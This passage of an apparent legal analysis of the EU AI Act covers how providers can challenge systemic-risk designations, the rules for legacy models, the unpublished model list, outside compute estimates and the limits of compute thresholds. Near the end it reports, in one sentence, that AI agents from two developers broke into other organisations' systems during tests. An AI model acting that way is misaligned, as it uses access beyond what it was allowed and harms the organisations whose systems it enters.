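Article 12 of the regulation also sets a rule for the AI Act as a whole that time limits begin on the working day after the event that triggers them. If this rule applies to Article 52(5), the company in the example can't safely count its six months from 12 January, which is why it waited until 14 July. Even if the rule doesn't apply, the company loses nothing by waiting the extra days.

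A second set of rules, still in draft, covers the AI Office's proceedings about AI systems under Articles 75c and 75d, which apply to finished products rather than models. These rules wouldn't apply to a dispute about a model's classification either. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published on 19 November 2026, supports the draft's rules on access to the file but asks for equal treatment on time limits.

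### Which decisions can a provider take to court?

Under Article 263 TFEU, a company can ask the General Court to annul a decision that an EU institution addressed to it. It can argue that the institution lacked the power to act, breached an essential procedural requirement, misapplied the law or misused its powers. It has two months from the day it receives the decision, plus a fixed 10 days that the court's rules add for distance. ByteDance challenged its gatekeeper designation on 16 November 2023, which was the last possible day if it received the decision on 6 September, as the start date of its gatekeeper duties suggests.

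The EU courts hear actions for annulment only against acts with binding effects that change the applicant's legal position. The applicant must also have something to gain from the annulment.

| Act | Can the provider challenge it? | What it would gain by winning |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Yes | The model leaves the class, though the Commission can designate it again |
| Rejection of a rebuttal | Yes | A new decision from the Commission |
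| Acceptance of a rebuttal | Usually not, except perhaps a condition in it | Removal of the condition |
| Decision to keep a designation after reassessment | Yes | A new decision from the Commission |
| Refusal to reassess | Probably, if the reasons are new | Proper consideration of its request |
| Entry on the public list | Doubtful, except for the disclosure of secrets | Removal of the entry or the secrets |
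| Draft decision letter | No | |

A provider has little reason to challenge the Commission's acceptance of its rebuttal, because it got what it asked for, and the General Court declared Apple's comparable actions over iMessage inadmissible. A provider might want to challenge only the condition that it notify again, but the court would hear that claim only if the Commission could have accepted the rebuttal without the condition. Competitors and campaign groups would also struggle to challenge an acceptance, because they would have to show that it concerns them directly and individually.

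It is less clear whether a provider can challenge a refusal to reassess. The Commission could argue that the refusal merely confirms the original designation, and the courts don't let companies use a confirmation to restart an expired time limit. But Article 52(5) gives providers an express right to have new reasons considered, so the refusal should count as a new decision if the reasons really are new. If the Commission doesn't answer the request, the provider can formally call on it to act. If the Commission still takes no position within two months, the provider has another two months to sue for failure to act.

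The list in Article 52(6) mostly records classifications that already exist, so challenging an entry would usually achieve nothing. An exception might be a model that the Commission lists without an earlier decision, when the provider says the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The listing would then be the Commission's first official position on the model's classification.

If a provider could clearly have challenged a designation or rejection but missed the deadline, it generally can't dispute that decision later when it contests a fine for neglecting its duties.

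Winning in court also helps a provider above the threshold less than it helps a designated provider. If the court annuls a designation under Article 52(4), the basis for the classification disappears. If it annuls the rejection of a rebuttal, the Commission has to decide on the rebuttal again, and under the guidelines the provider's duties continue in the meantime. The provider could leave the class immediately only if the Commission then accepted the rebuttal, either voluntarily or because the court's reasons required it to.

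### How closely do the courts look?

EU courts usually review an institution's complex technical assessments for manifest error rather than redoing them. In the 2005 Tetra Laval merger case, however, the Court of Justice held that judges must also check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusions. In the earlier Technische Universität München case, the court had required an institution with technical discretion to examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the affected party and give adequate reasons.

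A court would therefore be unlikely to decide for itself whether a score of 81% is equivalent to 85%. But it could annul a designation if the Commission had tested an old version of the model, ignored the provider's results or failed to explain why one dangerous skill outweighed a mediocre average. Such mistakes were decisive for Marketplace, but not for ByteDance, where they hadn't affected the result.

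Judges review questions of law in full, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind them. These questions include whether a provider can rely on safeguards, whether "exceptionally" is a separate condition, and whether wide reach is enough for designation. A provider with a good argument on one of these points has a better chance than one that only disputes the benchmarks.

The court has more power over fines. Under Article 101(5), it has unlimited jurisdiction and may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission fined a company EUR 200 million for not notifying its model, the court could reduce the fine to EUR 80 million without sending the case back, or raise it to EUR 250 million. The Commission's implementing regulation suspends the five-year limit for imposing a fine while the case is before the court, so a company cannot use up that time by prolonging the litigation.

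### Interim relief

Challenging the Commission's decision in court doesn't suspend it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, ByteDance's action took eight months, even under an expedited procedure. A provider that wants relief sooner must ask the President of the General Court for interim measures. It has to show that its case is plausible at first sight and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The President may also weigh the provider's interests against opposing ones, and will refuse the request if any one requirement isn't met.

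In *Bytedance v Commission* (order of 9 February 2024), the President of the General Court of the European Union dismissed ByteDance's request for suspension solely because it had not shown urgency, without holding a hearing or considering whether its legal arguments were plausible. ByteDance had asked only to suspend certain duties for new features and products, and the duty to report on how TikTok profiles its users.

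ByteDance claimed that the profiling report would reveal its business strategy to competitors. The President found that the full report would go only to the Commission and the EU's data protection board. ByteDance would publish only an overview, which it would write itself and which could omit business secrets. ByteDance had also described the information too vaguely for him to judge its value.

ByteDance's second claim was that limits on combining user data would keep it out of a new market, which the order doesn't name. The President considered this hypothetical because the law allowed ByteDance to combine the data with users' consent, and ByteDance had no evidence that users would refuse. The harm was also financial, and a company can normally recover financial losses by suing for damages later. ByteDance provided almost no figures and argued that nobody could quantify the harm, although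 it had produced an estimate.

According to the order, financial loss can justify interim relief if it could threaten the company's survival before the judgment, or substantially affect its market share in view of its size and the group it belongs to. The courts may also treat a loss as irreparable if nobody can quantify it even after it occurs.

Most AI providers would struggle to meet these conditions. Damages could in principle compensate a company for what it spends on testing, security and risk assessment, although it would also have to prove that the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion couldn't claim that the costs threaten its survival. A start-up might, if it filed its accounts, a detailed estimate of the costs and proof that its investors wouldn't cover them. Fear of disclosure is also a weak ground, because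 safety documents go to the AI Office and not to competitors.

For a provider above the threshold, suspending the rejection of its rebuttal would not lift the duties, because the rebuttal would be pending again and the duties apply during that time too. The provider would have to ask the President for a temporary exemption from the duties themselves. The President would then have to weigh the provider's costs against the danger of leaving a possibly very capable model without the required testing and security.

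A provider is more likely to get interim relief when the Commission plans to publish confidential information, because a later judgment could not make it secret again. This could apply if the Commission wanted to put a model's exact training compute on the public list and the provider could show that the figure was a trade secret. In the 2013 Pilkington case, the EU courts temporarily stopped the Commission from publishing confidential details of a cartel decision for this kind of reason. The provider would still have to explain exactly what competitors could learn from the figure, which ByteDance failed to do for its profiling methods.

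## What applies to models released before August 2025?

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which lawyers call legacy models, have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Companies keep training their models and selling new versions, so it matters whether the provider of a 2026 version of a legacy model also has until 2 August 2027 to make that version comply.

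### The three dates

Under Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Chapter V, which covers classification, notification and providers' duties, has applied since 2 August 2025. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) explains the earlier date by pointing to recital 179 and the rapid progress in general-purpose AI models.

The Commission couldn't enforce those duties during the first year. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the chapter on penalties took effect in August 2025 without Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose those fines, request information, evaluate models and demand corrective measures.

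Article 111(3) sets the 2027 date for legacy models. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but according to a legal summary on Mondaq, they did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The summary lists no changes for legacy models. The amendments also gave providers of some older systems that generate text, images or sound until 2 December 2026 to meet a transparency duty, but that duty applies to AI systems, not the models they are built on.

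The position of a provider therefore depends on where its model stood on 2 August 2025.

| | On the EU market before that day | Trained, in training or planned on that day, but released later | Planned only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the provider must comply | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2025 | From the outset |
| Notification, if training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP | Probably by 2 August 2027 | By 16 August 2025 | Under the ordinary two-week rule |
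| Fines possible | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 |
| Special allowances | No retraining where it is impossible | Help with difficulties, especially for first-time providers | None |

The deadline of 16 August 2025 comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which gave providers two weeks from the day the duty began. The deadline fell on a Saturday, so the EU's general rules on time limits may have moved it to Monday 18 August.

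A provider that missed this deadline but notified in, say, October 2025 probably won't be fined. The Commission has announced fines for providers "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026, and this provider was compliant by then. A provider that still hadn't notified on that date can be fined, but it could argue that the fine should reflect only the time since then, because Article 101 didn't apply before.

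A model is a legacy model only if it was on the EU market before August 2025. If a company sold its model in the United States in May 2025 and in the EU from September, it can't use the 2027 date. But if an American customer built the model into an app and sold that app in the EU in July, the Commission would regard the model as on the EU market from July. On the Commission's broad view of internal use, a company that used an unreleased model in July 2025 for a process essential to one of its services had also placed the model on the market. It may therefore be able to release the model publicly in 2026 and still claim the 2027 date.

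### Allowances for older models and newcomers

A company can't go back and apply rules from 2025 to a training run from 2023. The European Commission therefore doesn't require providers to retrain models released before August 2025, or to make them unlearn material, where this is impossible for something done in the past, where some information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must use its copyright policy and its public summary of the training content to disclose and justify each gap. For example, a company that collected web pages in 2023 without keeping a full record of the sites could explain this in the summary.

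These allowances concern training data and copyright. The guidelines contain no similar allowances for the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, so the provider of a legacy model above the threshold must have its evaluations, risk assessment, incident reporting and security in place by August 2027. That seems reasonable, since a company can test and protect an old model without knowing exactly what it was trained on.

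A provider still preparing its model on 2 August 2025 got no extra time to comply, but if it expected difficulties, it was supposed to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration only to companies that had not yet put a model with systemic risk on the market, so that they could release their models on time.

Signatories of the Code of Practice also had some leeway in the first year. The European Commission said in its FAQ that it would assume good faith if they didn't implement every commitment immediately, but that it would enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026. During enforcement, the Commission also plans to take into account that there are still few established external evaluators and that their methods may be inconsistent, and this allowance may last beyond the first year.

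### One model from pre-training onwards

A 2026 release can use the 2027 date only if it is legally the same model as the one on sale in 2025. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, including work that someone else does on the provider's behalf. It describes that run as the "foundational training run" that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data.

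Under the rule, the Commission does not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, and the provider remains responsible for later versions as well as the original release.

The April 2025 draft was stricter than the July text. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) explains that the draft applied the one-third rule to the original provider as well as to other companies modifying the model. If a provider used more than a third of the original compute to improve its own model, the result was a distinct model. The rule now covers only modifications by other companies, and according to Orrick, a provider's further development of its own model is "never a new model" under the July text.

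Paragraph 109 of the July text extends this rule to the transition. It says the 2027 date covers legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and refers back to the section on what counts as one model. The table applies this to five releases in 2026 by a company whose base model was on sale in the EU in July 2025.

| Release in 2026 | New large pre-training run? | Does the 2027 date apply? |
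|---|---|---|
| A compressed version that is cheaper to run | No | Yes |
| A reasoning version, made with reinforcement learning | No | Yes, under the guidelines |
| The old weights, trained on trillions of additional tokens | Unclear | Unclear |
| A smaller student, distilled from the base model after its own pre-training run | Yes | Probably not |
| A new base model, sold under the old name | Yes | No |

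Training on the additional tokens is hard to classify. It builds general capabilities from a large amount of data, which fits the Commission's description of a large pre-training run, but it starts from the existing weights, which makes it look like further development of the same model. The guidelines don't settle which matters more.

### Does a reasoning model from 2026 wait until 2027?

A company puts a base model on the EU market in July 2025 after training it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and, in March 2026, releases a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The new model is far better at mathematics and programming.

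Under the April draft, this would have counted as a new model with immediate duties, because the additional training took half as much compute as the original. Under the July guidelines, the company can wait until 2 August 2027, 17 months after the release. Clifford Chance, however, thinks the guidelines "lend weight to an argument" for the later date but don't resolve the question, and it advises companies to weigh all the relevant documents.

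The company can also point to a difference within *Article 111*. Under paragraph 2, the Act applies to older high-risk AI systems if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after a certain date. Paragraph 3, on general-purpose models, has no such condition, which suggests that the legislators did not intend changes to a model to end its transition period.

But the legislators may instead have thought the condition unnecessary for models because a heavily changed model is a new one. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models" and doesn't limit this to modifications by other companies. Nobody could use the reasoning model in July 2025, so in ordinary language the company first placed it on the market in March 2026. The Commission quotes the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important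 changes to its original performance. It applies that passage to other companies' modifications but not to the original provider's.

The purpose of the transition also counts against the company. Extra time makes sense for work that a provider can't undo, but this company did its reinforcement learning after the duties had begun to apply and could have planned the evaluations alongside it. A competitor that started a new base model in September 2025 and reached the same capabilities would have had to comply at once. The guidelines therefore favour companies that had a strong base model on the market before August 2025. The same-model rule normally keeps a provider responsible for later versions, but here it delays that responsibility for a much more capable one.

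The European Commission doesn't address these objections in its FAQ, which repeats the 2027 date without mentioning later versions. The Commission's best reply would be that providers need a rule they can apply without arguing about every update. A test based on how much a model has improved would be hard to apply to a product that changes every few weeks. The advantage is also temporary, since it ends for all legacy models on the same day.

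The company can safely rely on the guidelines with respect to fines, but its position under the Act itself is weaker. The objections are strongest when the later training used more compute than the original run, because calling the result an update is then artificial. The question could also reach the Court of Justice without action by the Commission. For example, if a copyright holder sued in a national court over a missing training summary, the judge could ask the Court whether the reasoning model is a legacy model.

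### When to notify a legacy model

The guidelines don't give a separate date for notifying a legacy model above 10^25 FLOP. The August 2025 deadline covered only models that providers intended to release after 2 August 2025. Since Article 111(3) postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", it should postpone notification too.

Article 111(3) requires compliance by 2 August 2027, and a provider that hasn't notified by then hasn't complied. A provider might argue that it has until 16 August 2027, because the Commission allowed two weeks when the duty first began in 2025, but relying on that argument would be risky.

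A legacy model can also pass the threshold later. If a company trained its model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP before releasing it in June 2025 and adds 4 × 10^24 in 2026, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Normally the company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model had passed the threshold. Because the transition covers the model's whole lifecycle, the company can probably also wait until 2027 in this case, though notifying early would remove the doubt.

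Waiting can help a provider that wants to file a rebuttal, because a model from 2024 will look much weaker beside the best models of 2027 than it did when it came out. A company preparing a similar model for release in September 2025 had to notify the Commission that August and couldn't wait for its competitors to improve.

The last day is still a bad time to file, because the provider has to fulfil the systemic-risk duties from 2 August 2027 even if the Commission hasn't decided yet. If it files in February 2027, the Commission has almost six months to decide before the duties begin. The provider also can't rely on the original version's scores if it has since released a better one, because under the same-model rule a strong reasoning version from 2026 counts as part of the model from 2024.

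Some providers may prefer to withdraw an old model before August 2027. Article 111(3) contains no exception for withdrawn models, although a company with nothing left on the market would have a good argument that most of the duties no longer serve a purpose. Withdrawing only the 2025 version wouldn't help if the 2026 version were still on sale, because the two are legally one model. A company that published the weights can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

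### Can the Commission designate a legacy model before August 2027?

The European Commission can probably designate a model released before 2 August 2025 as having systemic risk before 2 August 2027, although the provider wouldn't have to fulfil the extra duties until then. According to paragraph 107 of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) gives providers more time to comply but doesn't restrict what the Commission may decide.

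To designate a model released before August 2025, the Commission would have to use Article 52(4) and the Annex XIII criteria. It reserves Article 52(1) for providers that breached their duty to notify, and a provider that has until 2027 to notify hasn't breached it.

The guidelines and Article 111(3) conflict on when the duties begin. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model designated under Article 52(4) must comply as soon as it learns of the decision, with no exception for legacy models. The Commission could therefore demand adversarial testing immediately. But the provider of a legacy model has the better argument, because Article 111(3) covers all the obligations in the Act, regardless of how a model was classified as having systemic risk, and the Commission can't use guidelines to shorten a period that the legislators granted.

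An early designation would still require the Commission to put the model on its public list, and would start the usual time limits for the provider. If the Commission designated a model on Monday 11 January 2027, the provider would have to sue by 22 March, more than four months before it owed any of the duties. It could request a reassessment from mid-July, about three weeks before the duties began. The provider would also learn early that it should prepare for them.

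### When another company modifies a legacy model

A company that modifies another provider's legacy model generally can't use that provider's extra time to comply. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* describes the transition in Article 111(3) as helpful when both the original and the modified model were on the market before 2 August 2025. Clifford Chance concludes that the rules should apply to the modified version if a company significantly changes a legacy model after that date, though it expects questions about how this works in practice.

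The guidelines treat the original developer and a customer differently even if both produce the same reasoning model. If a customer downloads the base model and does the same 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it uses more than one third of the original compute and becomes the provider of the resulting model. It has to notify the Commission and fulfil the systemic-risk duties without any transition period, while the original developer can release an identical model and wait until August 2027. The later date might also apply to the customer if it trained the model through the developer's own online service, because the Commission may then attribute the modification to the developer, who controls the weights.

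The customer would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that, since the developer hasn't notified anyone, the base model isn't yet in the systemic-risk class. Classification doesn't depend on notification, and Article 111(3) postpones only the provider's obligations.

The customer may also have less information, because until August 2027 the original developer doesn't have to give companies that build on its legacy model the documentation required by Article 53. That documentation includes details such as the model's architecture and training data, which could help the customer estimate the original compute. If the customer doesn't know that compute and can't estimate it, its limit falls from 10^25 FLOP, one third of the actual figure, to the fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then make the customer a provider with immediate duties, although the same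 modification would have been well below the limit if the developer had disclosed the original compute.

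## Which models are covered, and what is public?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of December 2026, sixteen months after this duty began to apply, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Anyone who wants to know which models are covered has to rely on outside estimates of training compute and any information made public through the Commission's enforcement.

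### The missing list

The European Commission's page on Article 52 did not link to a list of models with systemic risk in late October 2026. The Commission did release an unrelated list when enforcement began in August, naming more than 180 organisations that signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

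Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publishing the list and doesn't specify what an entry must contain, so the Commission might say that it is still checking notifications. That would explain a delay for contested models, but not for a model above the threshold whose provider filed no rebuttal, because that model is already in the class and the Commission has nothing left to decide. The article also protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This may justify leaving out a detail or even an entry, but it would hardly justify withholding the whole list.

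Companies and campaign groups can't easily sue the Commission for failing to publish the list of models, because the list, like a change to the threshold, isn't addressed to them. A member state or the European Parliament could sue.

Individual decisions are even harder to trace. The European Commission's page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert, and the Commission's guidance for providers names no model that it has designated or exempted. This is weak evidence that no such decision exists, because these are general guides and Article 52 only requires the Commission to publish the list. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the model stays off the list and the public does not learn of the decision.

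The Digital Markets Act is more open, because it requires the Commission to publish its gatekeeper decisions, with business secrets removed. ByteDance could cite the decision on Bing and Edge in its own case. An AI provider preparing a rebuttal has no comparable decisions to learn from.

The AI Act gives the AI Office far more information than it gives anyone else. The table is based on the text of Article 52 and the European Commission's description of the documentation duties.

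| Information | AI Office | Companies that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Architecture and parameters | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Training data | Detailed documentation | Type, origin and selection | A summary |
| Systemic-risk classification | Yes | Through the list | Through the list |
| Arguments in a rebuttal | Yes | Not required | Not required |

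A company that builds on a model may therefore know the model's parameter count but not the number of tokens it was trained on, and the company needs both for the short compute formula. Providers can announce that they have notified the Commission, but Article 52 doesn't require them to.

### An outside count of 33 models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest entries date from mid-2025. To find candidates, Epoch looked at recent releases from companies with enough hardware, top benchmark scores, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It then estimated each model's training compute and rated its confidence in the estimate.

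| Epoch's confidence | Models | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| High precision (9) | Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Grok-2, Grok-3, Inflection-2, Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra | Parameters and data, hardware and training time, or the developer's own figure |
| Low precision (14) | Aramco Metabrain AI, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Inflection-2.5, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | Benchmark scores, reported costs or partial hardware details |
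| Speculative (10) | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | Comparison with other models and the developer's resources |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch has no high-precision estimate for any of them. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. There are enough uncertain cases to change the total considerably.

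Epoch's count also differs from the number of models in the legal class. It is worldwide, while the Act covers only models on the EU market or heading for it. Epoch includes Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but the Act requires more than 10^25. Epoch lists o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they share a pre-training run with GPT-4o, the Commission would treat all three as one model. Epoch's count could also miss some models, because estimates based on parameters and training data leave out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and the Commission includes that compute.

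Nearly all the models in this count came out before 2 August 2025. Providers of those that were on the EU market by then don't have to notify the Commission until August 2027. The count is missing most of the models that providers have had to notify the Commission about since August 2025. The ten latest items in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from September to November 2026, don't update it.

### Why recent closed models are hard to estimate

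When a developer publishes neither the size of its model nor the amount of training data, Epoch often estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses the curve to estimate the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates.

Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute it knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the threshold. The estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from the same method. If that estimate is also too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is about 7.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

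The method is less accurate for newer models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less training compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the training compute of later ones. Reasoning models also score higher by computing for longer when they answer, so their scores are a poor guide to training compute. Epoch therefore doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for models such as o1. Video models lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch estimated it for Sora and Veo from how well people liked their output and how much hardware their developers had.

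The lack of compute figures may not matter for the most capable models. Epoch's capability index in September 2026 ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Models at the top of such a ranking are among the most advanced almost by definition, so they have high-impact capabilities and belong in the systemic-risk class if they are on the EU market, whatever their compute. The missing figures matter more for lower-ranked models, where a factor of two in compute can decide whether the presumption applies.

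### How fast the number may grow

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027. The projection is about 10 in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030, the median projection is 235 models, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

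Epoch projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch then estimates the sizes of other training runs relative to the largest, roughly following the pattern since 2010. It includes only models it considers notable, and counts a base model and its later versions as one model.

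Epoch's mid-2025 list contains 23 models estimated at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Adding the projected 30 gives about 53 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the start of 2027, or between 33 and 103 across the scenarios. Each total is probably too low for its scenario, because it leaves out models trained since mid-2025 with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute available for AI and divided the share used for training among models of different sizes, following trends from 2017 to 2023. They also found that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. If the threshold instead moves with the largest model, the number stays roughly stable, with about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest and about 7 within a factor of three.

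Every real count for 2020 to 2023 fell within the 90% interval their method gave for it. But the intervals for the moving thresholds are wide, so the stability of those numbers is less certain than the medians suggest.

The Act uses a fixed standard for the presumption and a moving one for high-impact capabilities. If both forecasts are right, the Commission will receive notifications for more and more models that are far less capable than the most advanced, and more providers will have a plausible argument that their models lack high-impact capabilities.

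### What the information requests reveal

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, described two sets of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The article, published on 26 August, dates the requests to that week, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably too late.

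The first set went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, these companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

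The figure of 30 therefore does not show how many companies have systemic-risk models, since every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and a training summary. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the replies of all these companies, some of them Chinese, as being about safety and security. Euractiv's account is more reliable on this point because it comes from the interview with Virkkunen.

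The safety requests are some evidence of which companies have models with systemic risk, because questions about model security and external testing fit Article 55, which applies only to such models. A company that received the requests presumably has at least one model that the Commission places in this class. Companies that received none may also have such models, because Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers with which it was already in close contact.

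The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found those documents insufficient.

Virkkunen herself named OpenAI and Anthropic in November. She told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the two companies further questions on Friday 6 November (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to the first round of questions. Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later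 step, although Euronews had described the Commission as investigating the two companies.

She also said that both companies had reported incidents, another duty under Article 55. Her answer is therefore the clearest public sign that the Commission regards OpenAI and Anthropic as providers of systemic-risk models. It doesn't show which of their models are in the class or whether the companies notified them on time. Some of the incidents may involve models that weren't yet on sale, and lawyers Constantin mentions argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, an unreleased model involved in an incident might not belong on the list.

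### What secrecy can justify

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The name of a model on sale is generally known, so it does not qualify. The model's classification reveals little about how the company trained it, because the presumption has no upper limit. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP gets the same label as one trained with 2 × 10^27.

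The exact compute figure is easier to defend as a secret, since competitors could use it to work out how efficiently a company trains its models. The legal ground for listing some models is also easier to defend as a secret. If the Commission listed a leading model as designated under Article 52(4), competitors might infer that its developer had matched the best models with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could avoid this by listing the model's name without the legal ground.

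Secrecy matters most before release. If a company notifies the Commission in January about a model it plans to train in March, listing the model immediately would reveal the company's plans to competitors. Waiting until release would solve this for most models, but a model that its developer uses only internally would never be listed. That would be hard to justify if the model's existence were already public.

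Withholding the whole list causes practical problems, first for companies that modify other companies' models. Suppose such a company plans a modification of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and can't estimate the original model's compute, so it has to use the Commission's fixed limits. Its modification is below the limit for an original with systemic risk but above the limit for any other. The company therefore becomes a provider only if the original doesn't have systemic risk, and without a list it may not know which limit applies.

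Outsiders also can't tell whether a provider has broken the law. According to Financial Express, the Commission has launched a confidential tool that employees can use to report suspected violations. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2), but a company that suspects its supplier of failing to notify the Commission can't check first, because notifications are confidential.

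A list of names would only partly solve this problem. If a model trained with an estimated 4 × 10^25 FLOP were missing from it, the estimate might be wrong, the provider might have failed to notify, or the Commission might have accepted a rebuttal. Publishing a short notice of each accepted rebuttal, without the technical evidence, would let outsiders recognise the last case. For now, outsiders can request the decisions under the EU's rules on access to documents, although the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

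## Is the compute threshold still a good test?

The Commission can use training compute to identify a large model before training starts, which it can't do with test results. But compute has become a less reliable guide to which models are the most capable. The threshold now covers models that are well behind the best ones and misses some that come close to them. Raising it would cover fewer of the weaker models but miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

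### Why the legislators chose compute

The Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. Erben and colleagues think the two institutions probably set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP to capture models as capable as the best at the time. In its older Q&A, the European Commission estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

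The choice relies on scaling laws, statistical regularities linking the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger runs clearly led to smaller errors. Compute is less closely linked to useful skills. It gives some indication of a model's average performance across many tasks, but it is not a reliable guide to any single task. This is a weakness in a test for systemic risk, because one skill, such as attacking computer networks, may be enough to make a model dangerous.

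Heim and Koessler set out the main defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training it, using simple arithmetic. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the amount without learning how the model works. Large training runs are expensive, so the threshold spares small developers. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler knew that methods improve, but expected this to weaken the threshold gradually.

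They defended compute only as an initial filter. They argued that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and evaluation, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. They also thought regulators could attach precautionary duties to the threshold, provided those duties could be removed later. The Act follows the first part of this advice fairly well, since a provider above the threshold has to evaluate its model. It does less well on removing duties, because a provider whose model has become outdated has no express way to get it removed from the class.

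The figure is also harder to check from outside in Europe than this defence implies. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud companies. The Commission therefore depends mostly on what providers declare.

### Hooker's objections

The main critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere. Her central claim, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

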